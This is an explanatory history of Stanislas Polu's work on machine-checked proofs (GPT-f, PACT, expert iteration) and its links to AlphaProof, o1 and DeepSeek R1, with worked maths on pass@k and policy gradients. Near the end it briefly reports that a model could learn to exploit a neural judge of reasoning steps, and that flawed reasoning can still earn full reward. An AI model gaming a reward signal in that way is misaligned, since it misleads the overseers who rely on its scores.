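# Stanislas Polu on verifiable rewards, from expert iteration to o1-style reasoning models

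## Formal proof as a training signal: Polu's first work at OpenAI, 2019–2021

Stanislas Polu is a software engineer and AI researcher who worked at OpenAI on language models that write mathematical proofs a computer can check. A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. Most ways of improving one need people to write good examples or judge its answers, but in formal mathematics a program can check whether a proof is correct, and the result can serve as the reward in training. Researchers now call this a verifiable reward. It became central to the reasoning models that followed OpenAI's o1 in 2024. These models write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

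Polu came to the subject from engineering. He joined the payments company Stripe when it bought a start-up he had founded, he recalled in MLOps Community's *Agents & the $40M Bet on Multiplayer AI* (2026). He stayed nearly five years and, towards the end, tried out AI projects with friends. One applied a transformer, the network design behind modern language models, to fuzzing, which means feeding a program mutated inputs until a bug shows. The reward was calculated automatically from how far an input got into the program's compiled code. The project "didn't work at all", Polu said in a 2024 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Agents @ Work*, because transformers were so slow compared with the evolutionary algorithms that fuzzers already used. Polu turned to mathematics and joined OpenAI in September 2019, working from Paris. He left in September 2022, according to a host in *Agents @ Work*,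 and co-founded Dust, which makes AI agents for companies.

### Checking a proof and finding one

A formal proof is a proof in a language so exact that a program can check every step. People write such proofs in proof assistants, among them Lean and Metamath. Here is a complete one in Lean 3, the version of the time:

```
example (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : p ∧ q :=
begin
  split,
  exact hp,
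  exact hq
end
```

The first line states the theorem that, for any two statements p and q, "p and q" holds given a proof of p (named hp) and a proof of q (named hq). The lines between `begin` and `end` are tactics, commands that turn the current goal into simpler goals or close it. `split` replaces the goal "p and q" with two goals, p and q. `exact hp` closes the first and `exact hq` closes the second. If `exact hp` were used for both, Lean would stop with an error, because a proof of p is not a proof of q.

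Lean can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote the tactics. Han, Rute and colleagues (2021) explain in *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* that each tactic is a small program that builds part of a low-level proof term, and Lean's small trusted kernel checks the finished term. Polu told Latent Space that verification at this lowest level is "instantaneous". Running the tactics can take longer because some search for solutions.

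Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, even for a trivial fact. *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) works through a proof of 3 + 2 = 5 in Metamath, a system whose only rule is to substitute terms for the variables in a theorem already in the library. A sensible first step is to use the theorem that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. The goal fixes A as 3 + 2 and C as 5, but B could be anything. Setting B to 4 + 1 leaves two easier goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5, and the second is just the definition of 5. The rule also allows B to be 7 × 9, but the resulting goals are false and so can't be proved.

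A verifier is a procedure that decides whether an output is correct. Here it only has to compare the substituted theorem with the goal, while a prover must come up with the 4 + 1 and then with whatever the next goal requires. With 32 candidates at every step, there are more than 33 million possible five-step chains. Provers therefore use proof search, which means trying many possible steps and pursuing the most promising until the goal is closed.

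### Why put a language model in the loop

Polu hoped a language model could supply something like the missing B. "Transformers are very creative, but yet they do mistakes," he told Latent Space, whereas formal systems can verify a proof but search for one with mechanical tactics, "so you miss the creativity". The idea was to combine the two. In another 2024 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Dust's Gabriel Hubert and Stanislas Polu*, he emphasized that formal mathematics gives "perfect verification", while with informal mathematics people would have to check the model's output.

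Polu and Sutskever also compared formal proof to Go, which DeepMind's AlphaZero had mastered by playing against itself. Both domains have an automatic test of success, and they argued that both allow a system to generate its own training data. The comparison is weaker on this second point, because a Go program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength, while a prover needs a supply of statements worth proving.

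Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, had brought Polu in and advised the reasoning team closely. Five years later, Polu told Latent Space that the excitement when he started "was really about scaling the compute around Reasoning", and that Sutskever's strong belief in scale came before OpenAI published its measurements of how models improve with size. The official transcript describes this as a belief "we wanted to ingrain in the team", but a machine transcript of the same recording has "he" instead of "we". Polu did not distinguish compute for training from compute for search, and the work used both. He said OpenAI steered its researchers by rationing compute, and that he generally got what he needed because mathematics fitted the company's direction. A host cited Polu's blog as giving a total of over 10,000 fine-tuned models and 10 million hours on A100 chips.

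### GPT-f

The first system was GPT-f. The "f" stands for "formal", as Polu (2020) confirmed in *GPT-f paper*, a thread on the Metamath mailing list. Polu and Sutskever chose Metamath because a checker for it takes only several hundred lines of code, and a goal, together with the theorems proved so far, describes the whole state of a proof. Metamath's main library held about 38,000 proofs. They broke these into about 3 million steps, set aside about 1,000 proofs for validation and 1,000 for a final test, and trained on the rest.

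Each training example was a line of text with a goal followed by the step that a human proof took from it. After training, the model could read a new goal and write a step, made up of a theorem to apply and the terms to substitute. It wrote out the theorem's full statement instead of its name, and software looked the statement up in the library. Polu (2020) explained in a Lean chat thread also titled *GPT-f paper* that if the theorem was missing, or if the substituted version didn't match the goal, the kernel rejected the step before it entered the search.

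The search kept a queue of open goals. It took the highest-ranked goal, sampled 32 steps from the model, applied the valid ones and added the resulting subgoals to the queue. In the standard setting it did this 128 times per attempt and made four attempts at each theorem. At first it ranked each goal by the sum of the log-probabilities of all steps leading to it. Every further step lowers that sum, so the search explored many short lines of argument before extending long ones.

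To correct this, Polu and Sutskever trained a value function, which estimates how likely a goal is to be proved. They ran the prover on the training theorems and labelled every goal it visited as positive if the search had proved it and negative if not. They then trained the same model to predict these labels. A step helps only if all its subgoals are proved, so they set the value of each subgoal to the product of the estimates for all of them. If a step leaves two goals with estimates of 0.9 and 0.5, both get a value of 0.45. They then retrained the model on the new proofs and the labels, searched again using the value function to order the queue, and repeated the cycle. They likened this process to expert iteration, the method at the centre of Polu's 2022 work. The labels require no human effort, but the negative ones are noisy because a search of limited length may fail to prove a provable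 goal.

The figures below are for the model with about 700 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), measured on the validation theorems. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Setting | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Training on formal proofs only | 31.6% |
| Pre-training on general web text first | 39.6% |
| Further pre-training on code, mathematics papers and forum answers | 42.6% |
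| Two rounds of search and retraining with a value function | 47.2% |
| 32 attempts per theorem and searches twice as long | 56.5% |

Pre-training on ordinary text helped a great deal, and pre-training on mathematical text helped more. Increasing the model's size helped mostly when it was also pre-trained. Going from 160 million to 700 million parameters added under 3 points without pre-training and almost 8 with the mathematical mix. A 1.5-billion-parameter model did no better than the 700-million one, possibly because the set of formal proofs was so small.

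The rounds of search and retraining are the part of this work closest to later research on verifiable rewards. When Polu and Sutskever only added newly found proofs to the training data, the 700-million-parameter model gained 0.6 points over two rounds. When they also trained a value function, it gained 4.7 points, so most of its gain from its own searches came from the labels on goals, including failed ones. The 160-million-parameter model got more than half of its gain from the new proofs alone.

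Almost all of the gain in the last row comes from repeated attempts. Doubling the length of each search raised the score only from 47.2% to 47.3%. Going from four attempts to 32 added nine points, though each doubling of the number of attempts added less than the one before.

GPT-f proved 56.22% of the test theorems, which Polu and Sutskever used only once, at the end. The previous best system, MetaGen-IL, had proved 21.16%, but its networks had only around 300,000 parameters, and GPT-f also used more compute in training and in search. Polu and Sutskever's 160-million-parameter model, with no pre-training and no value function, had already reached 29%, so much of the improvement from 21% to 56% came from what they added afterwards.

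### Proofs the library accepted

Some of GPT-f's proofs were shorter than the human ones. Polu (2020) offered a first batch to the Metamath community on 26 March 2020, in *Deep Learning powered proof shortening*. The prover had access only to the theorems' statements. Alexander van der Vekens, who had written several of the original proofs, found that one had been cut from 33 essential steps to 16, and he thought the new versions were easier to understand. Another contributor promptly found a shorter proof than one of the machine's and suggested two geometry theorems as a test. The prover failed to prove either over a weekend.

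A second batch of shortened proofs in July showed a limit of the checker. Polu (2020) reported in *More proof shortenings from OpenAI's models* that the most dramatic case went from 247 steps to 14, and that proof and six others were added to the library. But readers noticed that some shortened proofs carried an extra condition on their variables, which made the theorem weaker than the one in the library. Another used a definition that the community had marked as off limits for new proofs. These proofs were valid but didn't meet the library's requirements, and people had to catch the problems because nobody had written those requirements into the checker. Polu agreed that the shortenings needed care and promised filters.

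By September the library had accepted 23 shortened proofs. Polu and Sutskever believed this was the first time a deep learning system had contributed proofs that a formal mathematics community adopted. When a reader objected, Polu said the words "deep learning" mattered, because older kinds of automated provers had contributed many proofs.

OpenAI also made the model available through a web tool for people writing Metamath proofs. In *OpenAI Proof Assistant for Metamath*, Polu (2020) warned that the model was still weak at basic algebra, which had few examples in the library. Within weeks, one user published a theorem with the tool's help. The tool later closed, and another user had heard that this was because too few people used it.

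Cost was the main complaint. Jason Rute, who worked on machine learning for theorem proving, pointed out in Polu's Lean thread that one pass of searches over the training theorems took 20,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $20,000. Christian Szegedy, whose group at Google had built a similar system months earlier, called the results "somewhat comparable" to those of the group's other provers and said the expense was unjustifiable in practice. Polu answered that training the model took only 500 to 1,000 GPU-hours. He said most of the compute went to exploration, as it had in DeepMind's Go programs. His answer explained where the money went more than it justified the amount. Several companies have since judged the field worth the expense. Axiom Math, Harmonic and Math Inc all work on AI tools for verifying proofs, according to Physics Today.

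### The move to Lean

Metamath was convenient for a first experiment, but it was awkward for most mathematicians because it has no high-level tactics. Formal texts in Metamath are also 10 or 20 times as long as the informal originals, compared with one to three times in Lean. By 2021 Polu was working on Lean with Rute and others. Lean's library, mathlib, had over 46,000 lemmas, which was large for the field but tiny as training data for a language model.

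Han and colleagues extracted more training data from existing Lean proofs. When Lean runs a tactic proof, it produces a proof term, which spells out much that the human author left implicit. They generated extra exercises from every piece of every term, such as predicting the next lemma, filling in a hidden part of the proof or guessing the theorem's name. They trained the model on these alongside the main task of predicting the next tactic, and called the method PACT, for proof artifact co-training. The success rate on 3,071 held-out theorems rose from 32% to 48%. Standard regularization against overfitting, without the extra exercises, raised it to only about 34%.

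A tougher test used 2,807 theorems added to mathlib after the team had collected its data, many of them about definitions the model had not seen before. The model proved 37%. Many of these theorems were easy, and a simple search over a fixed list of tactics proved 22% of them, compared with 10% of the original test set. The model's lead over the search therefore shrank from 38 points to 15. The team also reviewed a small sample of the model's proofs that were shorter than the human versions, which led to 19 changes to mathlib with GPT-f as co-author.

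PACT extracted more training data from each existing proof but added no new theorems to attempt. Han and colleagues saw the fixed set of theorems as the next obstacle, both for their own method and for reinforcement learning. A prover that keeps improving on a fixed set will eventually saturate, because it has already learned from the theorems it can prove and gets no new proofs from the ones it can't.

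## Expert iteration on mathematical statements, 2022

In Polu's next project, the prover attempted more statements and trained on the proofs it found. The method, expert iteration, came from board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) applied it to Hex, in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. The program combined a neural network (the apprentice), which proposed a move immediately, with a tree search (the expert), which simulated thousands of games before choosing one. In each round, the apprentice played against itself to produce positions, the expert searched for a good move in each position, and the apprentice trained on those moves. The improved apprentice then guided the next round of search. With a trained network to guide it, the search won 97% of games against the same search without it. Doubling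 the number of simulations instead gave a win rate of only 56%.

Self-play keeps problems at the right difficulty, but a theorem prover has no opponent to play. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022), Polu, Han and colleagues pointed out that there is no obvious way to turn a statement that is too hard into easier ones for practice. They argued that self-play mainly provides a curriculum, a supply of problems that get harder as the player improves, and that people could provide one directly by collecting statements of varied difficulty. The statements don't need proofs, because Lean checks whatever the prover finds.

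### One round of search and training

The experiments used a 774-million-parameter model, the same size as the main GPT-f. The team pre-trained it on web text and mathematical material, then trained it on human proofs from mathlib. Each round of expert iteration had four steps:

1. The current model searches for a proof of every statement on a fixed list, usually once each. One search expands up to 512 goals and samples eight tactics for each. This is the best-first search introduced with GPT-f, which most search-based neural provers have since adopted, according to *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024).
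2. Lean checks every tactic. The team keeps the searches that end in a complete proof and discards the others.
3. The successful searches provide two kinds of training data. Each tactic in a proof is an example of a good step for its goal. Each goal that a search visited is an example of proof size: its label is the number of tactics in its shortest known proof, or "infinite" if no search has proved it.
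4. The team adds the human proofs and the data from earlier rounds, removes duplicates, and trains a fresh copy of the starting model on the mixture. The new model does the searching in the next round.

The proof-size estimates replaced GPT-f's value function, which predicted only whether a search would prove a goal. The model sorted goals into 11 buckets. Bucket 0 was for unproved goals, bucket 1 for proofs of more than 20 tactics, and buckets 2 to 10 for progressively shorter proofs. The search ranked each goal by

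v = (1/10) × Σ b·p_b

where p_b is the probability that the model gives to bucket b. A goal with a 50% chance of being in bucket 10 and a 50% chance of being in bucket 0 scores 0.5. A goal that is certain to be in bucket 6 scores 0.6, so the search tries it first. The change helped only slightly. On held-out mathlib theorems it raised the share proved in one attempt from 55.6% to 56.3%.

The team first ran the loop on about 25,000 mathlib theorems, all of which already had human proofs. Eight rounds raised the success rate on the held-out theorems from 56.3% to 62.6%. The number of training theorems proved rose from 17,390 to 19,476, while the average proof length fell from 4.8 tactics to 4.0. By the end, more than 90% of the training data came from the model's own searches. Polu and colleagues suggested that in each round the model was finding new proofs of the same theorems and proving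 slightly harder ones.

### Training compared with more attempts

Repeated attempts had produced much of GPT-f's score, so the obvious alternative to this training was to keep searching with the same model. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts. For a single statement that each attempt proves with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of success is

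pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has probability p of proving a statement on each independent attempt, its chance of finding a proof in 64 attempts is about 47% when p = 0.01 and about 96% when p = 0.05. Training that raises p from 0.01 to 0.05 therefore roughly doubles the chance of a proof. Without that training, the model would need about 330 attempts to reach 96%.

If p = 0, the prover never finds a proof, however many attempts it makes. A language model rarely gives a tactic a probability of exactly zero, but a proof that would turn up once in a million searches will not be found in practice. The model can make progress on such a statement only through what it learns from easier ones.

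The team compared expert iteration, which retrains the model between rounds, with a loop that kept sampling from the first model. After each round, they counted the held-out mathlib theorems that each loop had proved so far. Expert iteration uses extra compute to search the training theorems and retrain, so they fitted a curve to the sampling-only results and shifted it to estimate how many theorems that loop would have proved if it had used the same extra compute for more attempts. Expert iteration still improved considerably faster, although the equal-compute figures for sampling alone are extrapolated rather than measured in a separate run.

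A second experiment tested the case where p is close to zero. The team wrote a program that generates inequalities from well-known theorems, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. An easy example is

2a(a − 68) ≤ (a − 68)² + a²

which follows because the square of the difference between a and a − 68 can't be negative. To make harder statements, the program combines inequalities up to six times, for instance by adding or multiplying them. Another setting makes the expressions inside them more complicated, but the number of combinations mattered more. Every statement is true by construction, so the prover wastes no time on false ones.

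The team generated 5,600 inequalities without proofs, 800 at each depth of combination. They wrote proofs for only 100 additional easy ones, at depth one. Expert iteration eventually proved six of the 800 inequalities at depth six, while the search-only loop proved none. Six is very few, but the model had never seen a human proof at that depth.

### Competition problems

The main target was miniF2F, a benchmark that Zheng, Han and Polu had built to compare provers across proof assistants (*MiniF2F*, 2021). It has 488 formal statements, split equally between validation and test sets. They range from school exercises to problems from the AMC and AIME, two American contests, and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Most are about algebra, number theory or inequalities, because geometry and combinatorics were hard to formalize.

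The formal versions are sometimes easier than the originals. In one AIME problem, the solver is given four equations and must find the value of ax⁵ + by⁵. In the benchmark's version, the solver is given the answer, 20, and only has to prove that it is correct. Lean's built-in tactics also contribute a lot to the results. Zheng and colleagues found that a search over a fixed list of tactics, without any language model, proved 18.0% of the test statements. GPT-f proved 24.6% in one attempt. In Metamath, which has no such tactics, GPT-f proved 1.3%.

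For the curriculum, student contractors formalized 327 exercises, 302 of them from two textbooks for contest preparation. Zheng and colleagues had found that a statement takes about 15 minutes to formalize, so this was roughly 80 hours of work before review. Each round now ran one search for each mathlib theorem and each generated inequality, and eight for each exercise. The whole process took the equivalent of about 2,000 days of computing on one A100 chip.

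| Model | Validation, 8 attempts | Validation, 64 attempts | Test, 8 attempts | Test, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-f with PACT, 2021 | 29.3% | – | 29.2% | – |
| New model before the eight rounds | 35.5% | 41.2% | 31.1% | 33.6% |
| After eight rounds on mathlib | 38.3% | 44.1% | 33.0% | 35.2% |
| After eight rounds on all the statements | 41.2% | 47.3% | 34.5% | 36.6% |

OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) reported, as its headline result, a rise in the share of validation problems solved within eight attempts from 29.3% to 41.2%. On the test set, the rise was from 29.2% to 34.5%. The 2021 model had done equally well on both sets, so the gap may be because the team made design choices while looking at validation scores. About half of the validation gain came before the eight rounds of expert iteration began, from changes such as new pre-training, more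 recent mathlib data and longer searches.

The table also shows that the model needed 64 attempts to reach 41.2% on the validation set before the eight rounds of training, and only eight afterwards. On the test set, the final model did better with eight attempts than the earlier one did with 64. One search took about 0.1 A100-hours, so the compute saved by making fewer attempts would equal the compute used for training after roughly 8,600 problems.

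More attempts would probably not have helped the final model much. It proved 33.6% of the validation statements in a single attempt and only 47.3% in 64 attempts. If every statement had had a 33.6% chance of being proved per attempt, 64 attempts would have proved practically all of them. The chance per attempt must therefore have been close to zero for most of the statements left unproved.

The added statements helped about as much as the eight rounds on mathlib. With 64 attempts, the mathlib rounds gained 2.9 points on the validation set and 1.6 on the test set, and the added statements gained a further 3.2 and 1.4. These gains represent few problems, since 1.4 points on the test set is about three. The prover solved only 100 of the 327 exercises. Polu and colleagues took this to mean that the set had too few problems of intermediate difficulty.

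### What the proofs looked like

The models solved 26 problems from the AMC 12, the AMC contest for the oldest students, along with six from the AIME and two adapted from the IMO. Only the model with the full curriculum solved the two IMO problems. One of them, from 1964, asks for a proof that if a, b and c are the sides of a triangle, then

a²(b + c − a) + b²(c + a − b) + c²(a + b − c) ≤ 3abc

The model proved it with a single tactic, shown here without a redundant fourth hint:

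```
nlinarith [sq_nonneg (b - a), sq_nonneg (c - b), sq_nonneg (a - c)]
```

The tactic `nlinarith` tries to derive an inequality by multiplying and adding known ones. The model supplied the hints that the squares of b − a, c − b and a − c are not negative. These are enough because a, b and c are the sides of a triangle, so a + b − c, b + c − a and c + a − b are positive. Multiplying (b − a)² by a + b − c, (c − b)² by b + c − a, and (a − c)² by c + a − b gives three products that add up to twice the difference between the two sides of the inequality, so that difference can't be negative. Lean did the algebra, but it needed the hints, and these squares don't appear in the problem.

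The formal version of the other IMO problem, from 1961, was much weaker than the original. Contestants had to find the conditions under which a system of equations has distinct positive solutions. The formal version states the conditions and requires a proof that they are necessary.

A third proof depended on a mistake in the problem statement. OpenAI's announcement featured an exercise about two functions, f(x) = Ax + B and g(x) = Bx + A, where A and B are different. On the day of the announcement, Bailey (2022) noticed in a Lean chat thread, *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems*, that the second definition used f instead of g. With that typo, f(0) equals both B and A, which contradicts the assumption that they are different. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, and the model's proof did set x to 0. Polu acknowledged that the error made the problem much easier, said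 similar mistakes had happened before, and added a footnote. Lean only checks a proof against the statement it receives, so a flawed statement like this one still produces training data.

Such errors were common in the benchmark too. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found that the formal and informal versions differed for more than half of the problems, and they published a corrected set.

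### Limits, and a rival system

OpenAI said the prover was still "very far from best-student performance" in these contests. Polu and colleagues thought its main weakness was that it could not chain more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning. It could propose an intermediate result and prove that first, but these results were usually shallow and rarely changed the structure of a proof. Larger models did better on each attempt, but they needed so much more compute that a smaller model with more attempts often did better for the same total compute.

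OpenAI's announcement worried some readers on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. In the comments on *OpenAI solves some formal math olympiad problems*, one person asked OpenAI's researchers to stop work that increased the risk of destroying the world. Another replied that this was among the best research on AI capabilities from an alignment perspective.

The method also depended on a supply of statements. Polu and colleagues suggested that continuous self-improvement in formal mathematics might only require generating enough suitable statements, perhaps by automatically translating ordinary mathematics. There was soon some evidence for this. The conference version of *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2023) cited a system for the proof assistant Isabelle whose score on the miniF2F test set rose from 29.9% to 35.2% with machine-translated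 statements and expert iteration.

Guillaume Lample was working on the same problem at Meta, also in Paris. Polu told Sequoia Capital that the two were "frenemies" who shared the same motivation. In *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022) changed both the search and the training. Their search picked a partial proof, worked on all of its open goals together, and used the results to update its estimates for every earlier step, whereas GPT-f's search picked one open goal at a time. They also trained the model continuously, and the search processes regularly loaded its latest version. Polu's team had waited for a full round to finish before updating the model.

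Using Polu's 327 exercises and mathlib, their system proved 40.6% of the miniF2F test set in 64 attempts, compared with 36.6% for Polu's. Training took 1,620 A100-days, though the system had reached 38.9% after 230. Their model scored 35.3% before any training on its own proofs, so much of the lead came from differences other than that training. They also reported 58.6% on the validation set, but that counts every problem solved at least once while the system was training on those problems, so it isn't comparable with Polu's 47.3%.

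Rival work by Lample and colleagues supported the main claim of the 2022 paper. On a set of Metamath theorems, a fixed model levelled off at 66% however often it tried, while one that learned from its searches passed 74%. They also found that the choice of training proofs matters. In a simplified setting of their own, training on only the shortest proofs raised the success rate from 40.6% to 78.1%. Polu's models often left useless steps in their proofs, and when a mathematician suggested removing these steps before training, Polu said the team was already looking into it.

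Neither group thought it was close to solving olympiad problems reliably. In *Paper*, a Lean chat thread that Rute (2022) started to discuss Lample's system, Timothée Lacroix, one of the system's developers, wrote that his team had strongly believed in OpenAI's hand-made curriculum but that statements alone didn't seem to be enough. Polu replied, "Agreed", less than four months after his own paper had suggested that self-improvement might come down to supplying statements. He later told Latent Space that an IMO medal had seemed "remote" at the time.

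Polu left OpenAI that September. He told Sequoia Capital that trying GPT-4 before its release triggered his departure. He found it "crazy useful" for everyday tasks, yet OpenAI was earning very little, even though its public service already offered a model he considered very good. He also suspected that creating an artificial mathematician would be hard with the technology of the time, and saw in his own research "not a dead end, but a very long slow path forward". He had another motivation, which he called contradictory. If the technology did lead all the way to artificial general intelligence, this was "the last train to build a company", because next time machines would do it.

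## AlphaProof, o1 and Polu's plateau forecast, 2024

Two years after leaving OpenAI, Polu said in the Sequoia Capital interview that language models' reasoning had been "pretty flat" for two years, and that reasoning was what mattered for changing the world. Longer inputs and support for images and audio had made the field seem to be moving fast, but he thought models still reasoned at the level GPT-4 had reached when OpenAI finished training it.

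An interviewer brought up the view of Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that progress is exponential and looks flat only between releases. Polu didn't rule it out. He had predicted a major reasoning breakthrough for 2024, and it "hasn't come yet". But he thought the delay might only reflect how hard it is to run the next generation of training clusters, where chips fail all the time. He saw two likely futures, one in which the big labs keep improving their models through scale, and one in which the technology plateaus and people eventually train good models on their own laptops. He declined to choose between them, and an interviewer remarked that Dust would "sort of win" either way.

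Polu was more confident about formal mathematics. Its verifier "has to unlock something at some point", he said, and although that hadn't happened yet, he remained "extremely bullish". His co-founder, Gabriel Hubert, recalled that Polu used to explain the work by saying "maths is the door to software, software is the door to the rest."

Sequoia wrote in its summary of the episode that both founders regard OpenAI's o1 as an incremental advance. The wording is Sequoia's, and the conversation seems to predate o1. Polu did mention o1 in the Latent Space interview published that November, but he only wondered how good it would be at function calling (operating other software) "if it ever gets" it.

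In the same interview, Polu discussed a result much closer to his old work. DeepMind had reached silver-medal standard at the IMO, which he called "mind blowing". He saw "nothing too magical" in the method, which he described as reinforcement learning plus a lot of automatically translated data. He also took the result as support for the OpenAI reasoning team's early belief in scaling compute.

The plateau forecast comes from a third interview, High Agency's *Predictions for AI in 2025*, dated 11 December 2024. According to the show's description, Polu offered a "contrarian view" that model capabilities may have been hitting a plateau since GPT-4. That is the show's paraphrase, but it fits what he had told Sequoia.

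### AlphaProof

DeepMind announced its olympiad result in July 2024 and published the method in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025). The system, AlphaProof, combines a transformer, a tree search and Lean in much the same way as Polu's 2022 prover. The network also learns to estimate how much of a proof remains. The system loses one point for every tactic it uses, so the search favours short proofs.

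The largest difference was the supply of statements. Polu's team had about 31,000. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical prose into Lean, a process called autoformalization. The model produced multiple versions of each problem, about 80 million statements in all.

Many of these translations were unfaithful to the original problem, but a mistranslated statement can still be useful for training. AlphaProof tried to both prove and disprove each statement, so it could learn from false ones too. The network trained on the proofs and disproofs found in these searches, and the improved network then searched again.

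For the hardest problems, DeepMind added a second round of training at test time. When AlphaProof couldn't solve a problem, a language model wrote a huge number of variants, such as special cases, generalizations and possible intermediate results. AlphaProof then ran its reinforcement learning on these variants and the original problem together. This took a lot of computation, but it produced easier practice problems from a hard one, which Polu's team had seen no obvious way to do.

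People translated the 2024 olympiad problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest in the contest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. AlphaProof needed two to three days for each of its solutions, while contestants get four and a half hours for three problems.

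Polu's phrase "nothing too magical" fairly describes AlphaProof's main training loop, which is recognizably the loop his team ran, applied to far more statements. The phrase leaves out AlphaProof's training at test time, which was already public when he spoke.

### o1 and a parallel drawn by Jason Rute

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 but said little about how the model worked. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling of Search and Learning*, note that OpenAI named reinforcement learning as the main technique, and *o1 a technical primer* quotes OpenAI's statement that the training teaches the model to "think productively using its chain of thought". OpenAI hid the raw chains of thought from users, partly for "competitive advantage".

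Seven minutes after someone posted the o1 announcement in the Lean users' chat, Jason Rute, Polu's co-author on the 2021 Lean work, wrote that o1's approach was "very reminiscent" of what works in formal theorem proving (Zulip Chat Archive, *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"*, 2024). He was referring to self-improvement through reinforcement learning and to test-time compute, meaning computation spent on a problem when the model is used. Rute also pointed out that AlphaProof kept training while it worked on a problem, whereas o1 only wrote a longer chain of thought.

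Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, mentioned in the thread that Daniel Selsam, a major past contributor to Lean, was working on o1. None of this shows that o1 descended from Polu's work.

The o1 model was not good at Lean either. George Tsoukalas, who worked on a benchmark of problems from the Putnam, an American university contest, gave the preview model the Lean version of the Putnam problem that OpenAI had used to demonstrate o1. The model left the intricate parts unproved and mixed up Lean 3 with Lean 4, so it did not produce a proof that Lean would accept.

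### From keeping successes to weighting them

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025 and described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). This published account makes R1 a better basis for comparison than o1, though OpenAI's method may differ.

In the simplest version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave a pre-trained model problems whose answers a program could check. The program compared final answers with known ones in mathematics and ran tests on code. The model also earned a small reward for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer. DeepSeek showed it no worked examples of reasoning. On problems from the 2024 AIME, its single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and its chains of thought grew much longer.

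This looks different from expert iteration, but the mathematics is close. Suppose a model gives probability π(y) to an answer y, and the reward R(y) is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The policy gradient is the change in the model's parameters that raises the average reward fastest:

∇E[R] = E[R(y) · ∇ log π(y)]

Wrong answers have R = 0 and drop out of the average. Each correct answer contributes ∇ log π(y), the same update ordinary training would make if that answer were an example to imitate. One small step of training on freshly sampled successes is therefore a policy-gradient step.

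Polu's 2022 loop was a looser match. It trained for many steps on a mixture that included human proofs and proofs from earlier models, and it found its own proofs through guided search rather than simply sampling them from the model.

R1's algorithm, group relative policy optimization, changes the weights. It samples a group of answers to the same problem and scores each one against the rest of the group:

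A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A is called the advantage. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The update makes the two correct answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. If only one of the eight were correct, it would get +2.65, so rarer successes get more weight. Other terms in the algorithm limit how much one update can change the model.

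Some of the learning thus comes from failures. In Polu's loop, failed searches helped the model estimate how hard a goal was, but they never directly made a bad tactic less likely.

When all eight answers are wrong or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. R1 therefore depends on problems of intermediate difficulty, as Polu's prover did.

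DeepSeek trained its final model with a method even closer to expert iteration. After a stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek sampled solutions from the resulting model, kept about 600,000 correct and readable ones, and added 200,000 examples of other tasks. It then trained the original base model on the mixture and applied more reinforcement learning.

### One long chain of thought

The systems differ more in how they search and in what the verifier checks.

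| | Polu's prover, 2022 | AlphaProof, 2024 | R1-Zero, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the model | One tactic at a time | One tactic at a time | A full chain of thought and an answer |
| Search | A separate program chooses which goal to expand | A separate program runs a tree search | The model tries, checks and abandons ideas in its own text |
| Check | Lean, at every tactic | Lean, at every tactic | Final answer or software tests |

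DeepSeek tried the older approach of tree search, modelled on DeepMind's Go programs, but a text has vastly more possible continuations than a board game has moves, and DeepSeek couldn't train a value model good enough to guide the search. It also tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning. Without a formal language, it was hard to define a step or tell whether one was correct, and the model could learn to exploit the mistakes of a neural network that judged the steps.

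Rewarding only the final answer avoids those problems, but a single reward at the end makes it hard to tell which early steps deserve credit, as Rute had described on the day of o1's release. In R1's training, every word of a correct answer gets the same advantage, including any detours and errors. Lean doesn't show which steps were useful either, and Polu's models also learned from proofs with useless steps, but every step in those proofs was valid. By contrast, a chain of thought can reach the right number by faulty reasoning and still earn the full reward.

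### Does the training add ability?

All this training starts from answers the model can already produce, so it might only make them more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after training on verifiable rewards, using pass@k with k ranging into the hundreds. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the original models scored higher when k was large, which means they could solve some problems the trained models no longer could. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions extended the range of problems solved.

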